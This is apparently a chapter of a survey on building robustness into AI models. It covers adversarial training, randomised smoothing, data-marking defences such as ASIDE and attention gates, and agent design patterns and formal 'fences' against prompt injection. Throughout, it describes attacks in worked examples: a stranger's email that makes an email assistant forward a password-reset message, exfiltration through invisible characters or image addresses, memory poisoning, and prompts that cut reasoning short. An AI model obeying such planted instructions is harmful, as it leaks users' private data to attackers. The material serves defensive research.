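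After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models generalised that refusal better than an unfiltered model did. This eases one worry about filtering, that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. The result fits the distinction between knowledge and behaviour only loosely, since refusing is a behaviour, but recognising a medical question takes much less knowledge than answering it.

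### Starting safety training at different points

Developers can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it, to teach a model how to respond. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when a model should first see this rewritten text. They used three interventions from earlier work. A language model rewrote harmful passages to keep their useful facts and explain the dangers. It also turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, the researchers inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to associate the two.

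They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced these materials at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on text rated safe. A fourth group trained on safe text throughout, without these materials.

The warning marker also makes possible another way of generating text, called SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam develops ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half most likely, according to the model's predictions, to be followed by the warning marker.

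Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after chat training that included safety examples, and again after further training on school maths problems. They also attacked the models by appending strings of characters that a search program had optimised to make each model comply. The best starting point depended on the test and on the way of generating text:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
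|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text, after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after chat training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Safety after further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an optimised string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Before chat training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This agrees with the earlier evidence that removing bad examples works poorly for shaping behaviour. It is also compatible with the biology result, which came from tests of what a model knew, while these tests measured whether a model would go along with a harmful request.

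Starting earlier had other advantages. Under ordinary sampling, models with a 0% or 20% start were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. Average scores on general ability tests were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly when the interventions had started earlier, especially with the warning marker. That may be why SafeBeam, which depends on how well the model predicts the marker, usually worked best with an early start.

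For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model may learn safe behaviour more deeply once it has a grasp of language and general facts. They acknowledge that models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it, but reply that more material didn't consistently make the models safer. That rules out quantity as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate timing. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only their position. It would also repeat the pretraining, because the reported variation under ordinary sampling comes from generating several sets of answers.

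### Whether earlier is better

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds some evidence for a later start. It reports that training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a language model behave worse, and that extra text about well-behaved ones makes it behave better. It also found that adding the good examples late in pretraining was efficient and effective. Adding them late lets a team revise the examples without repeating the whole run, or apply them to a model someone else has pretrained.

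It is therefore better to exclude knowledge early, because removing it from a trained model is hard, but an early start is not always better for teaching behaviour. The results of Sam and colleagues suggest that a developer should choose the starting point and the finished model's method of generating text together. With SafeBeam, the best starting point may still be unclear, because an early start was safer on most tests but a later one gave better resistance to the optimised strings.

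None of these results support leaving safety until after pretraining. The models with a delayed start were trained only on safe text until then, so the training data had to be sorted before training began. The developer can still postpone the rewritten and marked material. A developer that introduces this material after 60% of training and later finds a fault in it can return to the model saved at that point and repeat 240 billion tokens of training instead of 600 billion.

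## Building resistance into the model

Training data determines which patterns a model can learn. The training procedure and the architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations inside the model) also affect how easily an attacker can exploit those patterns.

A simple classifier shows why a change too small to notice can cause an error. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is above zero. Random noise that raises or lowers each pixel by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and lower all the others by the same amount. This moves the total by 3, a hundred times as far, although each pixel still changes by only 0.03.

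### Training against a searching attacker

Adversarial training, the method of the 2017 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, exposes a model to such changes while it is still learning. The developer first sets a limit ε on the change to each pixel value. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. Training then repeats these steps:

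1. Take an image x with correct label y, and add a small random change d.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would make the model's answer worse.
3. Move every value a short step in the harmful direction, and cut back any change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often ten times in all.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image x + d, with y still as the correct answer.

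Steps 2 to 4 are the inner search for the worst allowed change, and step 5 is the outer update. Each round of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-round search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eleven.

Developers have tried to reduce the computation the search requires. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a ten-round search with a one-round method on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. At the smallest of four limits, the ten-round model classified 23.8% of attacked images correctly and the one-round model 22.7%. At the largest limit, the ten-round model classified 4.1% correctly and the one-round model classified none, because it had learned to resist the weak search but not a stronger one.

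Training on a stored collection of old adversarial images takes even less computation, but it suffers more from the same weakness. The simple classifier could adjust its weights to ignore one stored pattern of raised and lowered pixels, but the attacker could compute the worst pattern for the new weights just as easily. Adversarial training repeats the search after every update, so the model always trains against its current weaknesses.

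Language model developers often have nothing better to train against than a stored collection of known jailbreaks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to a game of whack-a-mole. It adds that adversarial training is hard to apply to language models because nobody can list every way of rewording a harmful request.

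Training a model for too long can make it less resistant to attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy on attacked test images rose sharply at about the hundredth pass through the data, when training switched to smaller steps, and then declined as training continued. A team therefore needs to test the model against attacks during training and keep the version that resists them best.

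RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 2017 paper tested its models with its own search, so its figures aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 43.21% for a 2020 model built for fast training and 70.69% for a 2023 model. Among the 98 entries that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined, the most robust reaches 75.28%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different first-place entry, which has the same architecture.

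This is steady progress on a narrow task. The best model still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong, and the attacker may change each value by only eight levels. Zaremba and colleagues quote Carlini's harsher 2024 verdict on the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

### What resistance costs in accuracy

Robust models usually do worse on unaltered images. Papers on defences rarely show by how much, because they seldom report how well an ordinary model does on the same task. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench:

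| Images | Allowed change | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, attacked | Average shortfall against ordinary models of the same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

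For about half the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the figure for a related architecture. With exact matches only, the average shortfall ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The comparison also can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other differences in how developers trained the two sets of models. Still, the shortfall is too consistent to be an accident. Only two models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

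Tsipras and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known argument that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose one feature of an image predicts the label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Another 10,000 features each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so any single one is almost useless. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time.

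Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that uses the faint features. An attacker who can shift each of them by 0.06 reverses the sign of their mean and makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the large feature, which limits it to 95% accuracy. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy by about five points, and longer training doesn't recover them.

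The argument assumes that an attacker can make the useful evidence for one class look like evidence for another. This doesn't seem to be true of photographs when changes are limited to eight brightness levels, because a person still recognises the frog. Human vision is thus a rough example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust to these changes. If so, the losses in the table come from current methods, and more data or larger networks might reduce them. The argument may still hold for X-rays. If early pneumonia differs from healthy tissue by only a few brightness levels, an attacker can erase the difference and no classifier can recover it.

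A team has to decide whether robustness is worth the accuracy it currently sacrifices. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If attacks on the ordinary model always succeed, the robust model has a lower expected error under Goodfellow's formula, from the section on threat models, only when attackers submit more than about 7% of the images. The hospital expects hardly any such attackers, so the robust model would probably make more errors there. A site that screens uploads for banned pictures might see fewer errors with the robust model, provided its uploaders made only small changes to the images.

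### Certificates from random noise

A model that scores well against AutoAttack may still fail against a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, gives a certificate for each prediction. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often.

This vote is stable because images close to each other have similar noisy copies. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the noise level. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

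If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, he can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/s and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/s. Even in the worst case, the two labels can't tie until r reaches

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the vote, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

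That distance is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over them can move each by about three brightness levels out of 255. Brightening the whole image by 5% of the full scale is a change of length 2.8, far more than the certificate covers, though it would hardly bother a human viewer.

Certificates also take a lot of computation. The system can't know pA exactly, so it uses the vote counts to calculate a lower bound that holds with high confidence. With s = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 100 copies that all get the same label certify a radius of about 0.75. Ten thousand unanimous copies certify about 1.60, so 100 times as much computation only roughly doubles the radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides details, such as faint shadows on a chest X-ray, and so the classifier makes more mistakes.

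The underlying classifier has to handle noisy images, so developers usually train it on them. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2023 alternative in which a pretrained diffusion model (a type of image generator) removes the noise before classification. A team could use this to add smoothing to a classifier it has already trained.

Like the certificates against poisoning, this one doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct. If the classifier relies on the mark in the corner of the X-ray, smoothing may certify the wrong diagnosis. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping, rotation, a new scanner or a swapped patient file, unless the resulting image falls within the radius. It has no direct equivalent for the email assistant, because nobody can add bell-curve noise to a word.

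### Marking data inside a language model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) addresses the confusion of data with instructions that makes prompt injection possible. Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "forward" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it as a command or a stranger put it in an email, so the model has to distinguish the two cases from the surrounding text.

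ASIDE gives a token a different embedding when it is part of the data rather than the instructions. It rotates each successive pair of numbers in the embedding by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For example, an embedding that begins 3, 1, 2, 5 would begin −1, 3, −5, 2 after rotation. The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, so the model can distinguish data from instructions starting at the first layer. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters.

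The software around the model supplies the labels. An email program, for example, can label text its user typed differently from text that arrived by mail. A stranger can't turn an email into an instruction by copying the markers that normally surround the user's words, because the rotation doesn't depend on the email's content.

Zverev and colleagues tested six pretrained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: three versions of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Mistral. They fine-tuned each on 51,800 examples of instructions, inputs and answers, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the rotation on the same examples, using text markers and a prompt to show which part was data.

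Their main test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. ASIDE raised this separation score by between 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B, from 68.7% to 81.0%) and 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). The Mistral result is less impressive than it looks, because Mistral also became worse at following legitimate instructions in the same test, falling from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that this measure of usefulness is unreliable, since Mistral's score on another one rose slightly. The other models stayed about as useful as before.

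ASIDE also made planted instructions less effective. On BIPIA-text, a benchmark with attacks hidden in material such as emails and web pages, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. For attacks hidden in computer code, it fell from 15.3% to 8.8%. But when an attack placed its instruction both before and after the data, the average fell only from 45% to 36%, and for Llama 2 7B it rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. On four benchmarks of attacks typed by the user, the success rate fell by at most 9.4 percentage points, and on one of them the average didn't change.

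In a further experiment, Zverev and colleagues took a model trained with ASIDE and gave the planted words the embeddings of instructions, changing nothing else. The model then obeyed those words almost twice as often, which ties the benefit to the rotation itself.

ASIDE has features of both a built-in defence and one added later. Zverev and colleagues added it to models that companies had already pretrained, using at most two to three hours of fine-tuning on machines with eight specialised chips. But the finished model depends on the rotation, and removing it cleanly requires further training. The software around the model is the part that has to be planned early, because it must keep track of where each piece of text came from until the text reaches the embedding step. An assistant that pastes the user's request and the inbox into one string loses that information.

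### Attackers who know about the marking

These experiments tested ASIDE only against fixed attacks that nobody had optimised to defeat it. ASIDE may do worse against an attacker who studies it, as the 2017 detectors did.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried ASIDE on a more demanding model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in steps and uses tools. Their team shares three members with the original ASIDE team. They tried several ways of adapting ASIDE to the model, and the version they chose completed only 9 of 95 ordinary office tasks (about 9%) with no attacker present, compared with 63% for the unmodified model. In most of the failures, the ASIDE version never managed to use a tool. In one case it wrote that it was fetching a to-do list and then stopped.

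Zverev and colleagues had limited ASIDE to single questions that clearly separated instructions from data. A better adaptation may exist, but an email assistant that resists attacks is still no use if it can't open the calendar.

Shilov and colleagues' own method, Heads of Security, applies the label later. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The method multiplies a head's attention to untrusted tokens by a learned number, or gate. If a head would divide its attention equally between the user's request and a stranger's email, a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the email changes the split to about 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the email, so the model can still summarise it. Training sets 18,432 gate values in GPT-OSS-20B and leaves the model's other parameters unchanged.

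Shilov and colleagues tested this method against adaptive attacks. They trained another language model by trial and error to write planted instructions, repeating the training against several targets. The best resulting attacker succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B without a defence. It succeeded 85% of the time against a version fine-tuned with SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore planted instructions, and 10% of the time against the version with gates. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%.

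The low figures may overstate the gates' robustness. Attackers trained directly against the gated models did worse than attackers trained against SecAlign, probably because they succeeded too rarely to learn much. An attacker with a better training method might succeed more often. When Shilov and colleagues used an attack with full access to the model, the gates roughly tripled the computation needed to succeed on half the test cases but didn't stop the attack. Shilov and colleagues also claim that the gates resist adaptive attacks better than ASIDE does, but their main results for those attacks don't include ASIDE, so how well it resists them remains unclear.

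Another related design, in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025), feeds the label into the model's intermediate layers.

The defences had different side effects. With SecAlign, Llama's score on a hard multiple-choice exam fell from 56.3% to 16.1% when the prompt included five worked examples, because the model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. The gates left that score almost unchanged at 54.8%, but lowered Llama's success rate on one set of agent tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%. They also reduced how often GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about a planted instruction, from 11.0% of cases to 3.1%.

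All these methods depend on correctly separating trusted from untrusted text. Some legitimate tasks require an assistant to follow instructions in text that would normally be untrusted. For example, a user who asks an assistant to install a program wants it to follow the instructions on the program's website.

### Size and thinking time

So far there is only weak evidence that making models larger will, by itself, make them robust and remove the need for some of this work. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, who found that larger language models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so. Zaremba and colleagues also cite a comparison in which models trained with more computation were less resistant to jailbreaks.

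Size helps more when combined with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged both the network and its training data. Their best model had about a billion parameters and trained on about five billion examples. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, it correctly classified 71% of attacked images and 83.9% of unaltered ones. Its accuracy on attacked images was more than ten points above earlier results.

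Reasoning models can use computation in another way, by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text, which the attacker filled with attempts to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. In most such tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained it against these attacks.

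Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also improved performance on ordinary tasks, so not every way of gaining robustness reduces accuracy.

Longer reasoning did little to stop the model from answering requests for harmful information. However long the model reasoned, an automated attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed, because it could reword a request until the harmful purpose no longer showed. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since answering the reworded request often broke none of them. That explanation is plausible, but the attacker may still have obtained something useful.

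Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but it doesn't stop someone with a few hours to spare. The team also found a prompt that makes a model cut its reasoning short, which made o1-mini in particular easier to attack. A monitor could check for unusually short reasoning.

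Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on smaller open models. They set the length of each model's reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by forcing it to stop or continue. QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the shortest length and about 75% at the longest. Its resistance to users trying to extract a secret from its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests again hardly changed.

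The prompts in the injection test included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data. Wu and colleagues think this rule was the main reason for the improvement, because longer reasoning gave the models more chance to notice and apply it. The designer still had to write the rule and mark the data.

Longer reasoning can also give an attacker more opportunities. Each token of visible reasoning may have a small chance of revealing a secret, and these chances add up over a long text as they do over repeated attacks. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning kept a secret fell by roughly 60% as the reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues simulated a model that could call tools while it reasoned, its resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% at 8,000 tokens. The email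 assistant could therefore send a message while still reasoning, before it had worked out that it shouldn't.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computation for reasoning helps most when attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. Under this hypothesis, the computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training. A team that skips robustness work during training would then also gain less from the later computation.

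Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released well after GPT-OSS-20B. The attacker succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 97% against the undefended older model and 10% against the older model with gates. The newer model's improvement over the undefended one may come more from OpenAI's safety training than from size or reasoning. But the invented requirements for the email assistant allow at most 1% of attackers to succeed with a hundred messages each, and no model in these tests has been shown to meet such a standard on its own.

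## Limiting what a deceived model can do

If no model reliably ignores planted instructions, the software around it has to limit the damage when it follows one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can fool the model. They require that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no access to tools that could change or reveal something they shouldn't. Its answers need limits too, because an answer can include an image whose web address contains private data, and displaying the image sends that data to whoever runs the site.

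Least privilege alone wouldn't achieve this, because the email assistant must be able to read and send mail, and an attacker needs only those two permissions. Under the new rule, what the assistant is allowed to do depends on what the model has read so far. Unlike ASIDE or the trained defences that adaptive attackers get past, the rule doesn't rely on the model to tell an attack from ordinary text.

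### Six ways to separate text from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that follow the rule to different degrees:

| Pattern | What it isolates | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list, if he writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
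| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about his own document |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads it but has no tools | Change what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before anything untrusted arrives, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that passes through the program |
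| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query that the model made from the request |

A shop's chatbot can use the action selector, in which the model matches a customer's question to a prepared action, such as sending a link to the last order. The software carries out the action without showing the model the result, so text planted in the shop's data never reaches the model. But the developers have to think of every action in advance, and the chatbot loses much of a language model's flexibility.

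Map-reduce suits large collections of documents. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is one of those invoices. The agent then sends the files marked yes. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can get that file treated as an invoice, but a fake invoice would have done the same.

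Context minimisation defends against attacks by the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text designed to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the request from the model's context, so the model writes the quote without seeing the added text.

### Redesigning the email assistant

In a naive design, the assistant's model works in a loop, reading the result of each tool call before choosing the next one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this as one of the most common agent designs. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book an hour with the accountant next week. The model searches the inbox for "accountant" and finds a stranger's message with instructions to forward the bank's password-reset message to an outside address. If the model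 obeys, nothing stops it from finding the reset message and sending it. The stranger could also make it fill the calendar with false entries.

A plan-then-execute assistant writes its plan before it opens any mail:

1. Read next week's calendar.
2. Read the latest thread with the accountant.
3. Send a proposed time to the accountant's address, taken from the user's saved contacts.

The software blocks any call outside this plan. A stranger can still add text to the model's input, for example by sending a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. But he can't make the assistant forward the reset message to him, because the plan has no step that sends anything to his address.

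He can, however, alter the body of the email to the accountant. He could ask her to pay a bill into a new account, or include a link to a fake login page. Del Rosario and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent plans to summarise a report from the web and email the summary to a chief executive. Whoever controls the website can get a phishing message delivered to the executive without changing any step of the plan.

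The plan stops an attacker from choosing the recipient only if it names the recipient in advance. If the user says "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation", the assistant has to find the addresses in the mailbox, and an attacker may be able to influence that list. If the user asks for a reply to the attacker's own message, the attacker is the planned recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in that message could make the assistant search for private information and encode it in the reply as invisible characters. The plan therefore has to fix the search terms as well as the address, or the attacker can choose what the assistant looks for.

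Del Rosario and colleagues would also give the assistant each tool only for the step that needs it, so it cannot send mail while reading the calendar. They note that a rigid plan is a problem if it was wrong from the start, and suggest letting the planner revise it. But if the planner reads the mail before revising the plan, text planted in the mail can influence the new plan.

In the dual-model design, the planning model never reads mail. It uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract the times the accountant has suggested. Ordinary software stores the answer and gives the planning model only a label for it, such as $TIMES. The planning model can write "send the first of $TIMES that is free", and the software fills in the value when it makes the tool call.

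An attacker's remaining options depend on what the quarantined model can read and return. If it reads the whole inbox and drafts the reply, planted text can make it copy the reset message into the draft, which the planning model will send without reading. If it reads only the accountant's thread and can return only dates and times, an attacker with a message in that thread can do little more than suggest a false date or time. The filter in the first section, which was planned from the start, imposes similar limits.

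The safest version has to write its replies from a template, such as "Could we meet at [time]?" If the user also wants it to answer the accountant's questions, the quarantined model has to return free text, and an attacker can alter that text.

In the code-then-execute design, the planning model writes a whole program. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, labels each value in such a program with its source and checks the labels before every tool call. It could block an email to the accountant that contains text from the bank's message.

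### Measuring what an injection adds

Designers also need a precise definition of what these systems should prevent. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, rejects two obvious definitions. The first is noninterference, a classical standard which requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data. An assistant that tells people requesting a meeting when its user is free would violate this standard even when working as intended. The second counts every planted instruction the system obeys as a breach, even though someone who plants "send your calendar" may learn only what he could have learned from a genuine meeting request.

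Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, which is the software that allows or denies each tool call, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Let s1 and s2 be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

an attacker can tell s1 from s2 using the real agent ⇒ an attacker can tell s1 from s2 using the reference agent

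The attacker may send different messages to the two agents. Suppose the user's reset code is either 4417 or 9052. The reference agent never mails the code, so its replies look the same in both cases. If a planted instruction makes the real agent add the code to a meeting reply, its replies differ between the two cases, so it isn't relatively secure.

This definition can be too lenient. Suppose an agent is meant to tell callers only whether one guess at a code is correct. An attacker can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so under the definition, an injection that reveals the entire code leaks nothing extra, even though a single guess normally reveals only a yes or a no. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the messages to the reference agent can't depend on the secret.

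### When to take the tools away

Dongol's main theorem is about a fence, a rule that makes the monitor withdraw tools. It shows that injections add no leaks if the monitor withdraws every tool they could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them. This holds for every plan and for any text that the model might mistake for an instruction. The theorem assumes that each instruction the model obeys causes a single tool call, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys.

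The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent tries to make an injected call, the monitor silently denies it, so the attacker sees nothing and the reference agent can wait. Every other step belongs to the plan, and both agents take it in the same way. This matching also satisfies the stricter definition.

Three small examples show why the timing matters. In each, an agent that can send mail reads an attacker's email and a secret, and the plan withdraws the sending tool at a different point:

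| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read the secret, withdraw the tool | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, withdraw the tool, read the secret | Private data already in memory, for example from an earlier session |
| Early | Withdraw the tool, read the email, read the secret | Nothing |

An assistant that runs all day needs its tools restored for the next request. If the attacker's email is still in the model's context when the sending tool is restored, the model can follow the email's instructions. Dongol therefore restores tools only at the start of a fresh session, after the system has cleared everything the model retained. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, a web page caused the model to store an instruction in its long-term memory, which the system loaded into every later conversation. A defense that restores tools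 in fresh sessions has to treat such a memory as untrusted text, or the attack can continue in the new session.

Fences also block some legitimate work. The email assistant has to read the accountant's message before it can answer, but the fence then stops it from sending a reply. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same fence and can't answer either. A monitor that denied every call would also pass the test, so a team has to separately measure how many tasks the assistant completes.

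Dongol also applied the definition to dual-model agents. Without labels on the data, the quarantined model can quote the user's private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. In a version with labels like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks that reply, but it also blocks a legitimate one, because the model had access to the notes when it wrote both. Labels can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. For example, a plan might send 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but an injected answer can make the choice between them depend on the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this leak, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

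### What the theorem doesn't cover

The proofs are about 31,600 lines long and written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Dongol generated them with help from AI tools, but the checking doesn't depend on those tools. The checking rules out mistakes in the derivation, but it doesn't establish that a real assistant behaves like the formal one.

The theorem covers only leaks. An injected instruction that fills the calendar with false entries or orders a payment can do harm without revealing anything. A fence that covered the calendar and payment tools would stop the injected calls, but an attacker could still change the amount of a payment already in the plan.

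The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every call, such as the naive email assistant and many like it, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Nor does it cover a search engine run by the attacker, since a query can reveal private data and the attacker can tailor the results to the query. If an injection can run a whole program, it might overwrite a value that the plan later sends. Running such programs in a sandbox that discards their changes restores the guarantee if the fence covers reading as well as other calls.

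The surrounding software has to meet several conditions too. Every call and every read of untrusted text must pass through the monitor, so an agent with an unmonitored browser isn't protected. The attacker must not be able to see refusals, for example in an error message. Outsiders must not be able to add content to sources that the system treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations. More generally, isolation fails when someone misconfigures the environment. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that this had happened in its own tests.

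### What isolation costs in usefulness

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks where information goes by labeling each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. Combined data takes the most restrictive labels of its parts, so one untrusted email makes the model's whole context untrusted. A policy can then block calls such as sending mail to an outside address. To keep the context trusted, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model extract restricted answers from them, much as in the dual-model design.

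Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner, so the extra machinery made the agent slightly less useful. With the checks on for both, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, an early reasoning model. Presumably the checks block many of the basic planner's later calls because it reads everything directly. The results suggest that better models can recover some of the usefulness lost to isolation.

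Other defenses reduce task completion more. *AutoDojo* (2026) measured how often agents completed AgentDojo tasks when they weren't under attack. DRIFT, which limits an agent to steps derived from the user's request and has a language model check for conflicting instructions, lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent, which sets rules for each tool and its inputs, and ROPE, which traces where sensitive inputs come from, lowered it by at most 7 points. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced completion the most on four of the five models. Most of these models were small and cheap, and a stronger one might plan better.

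*CapLite* (2026) compares its own defence with four others on 15 small models, this time with attacks present:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | About 27% | 20 | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |

CaMeL failed in 20 of 13,935 attempts. The defences that let the agent do more also let through more attacks. CapLite used fewer tokens per task than an undefended agent, which used 28,000, so isolation doesn't have to make an agent use more tokens. The comparison comes from CapLite's developers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

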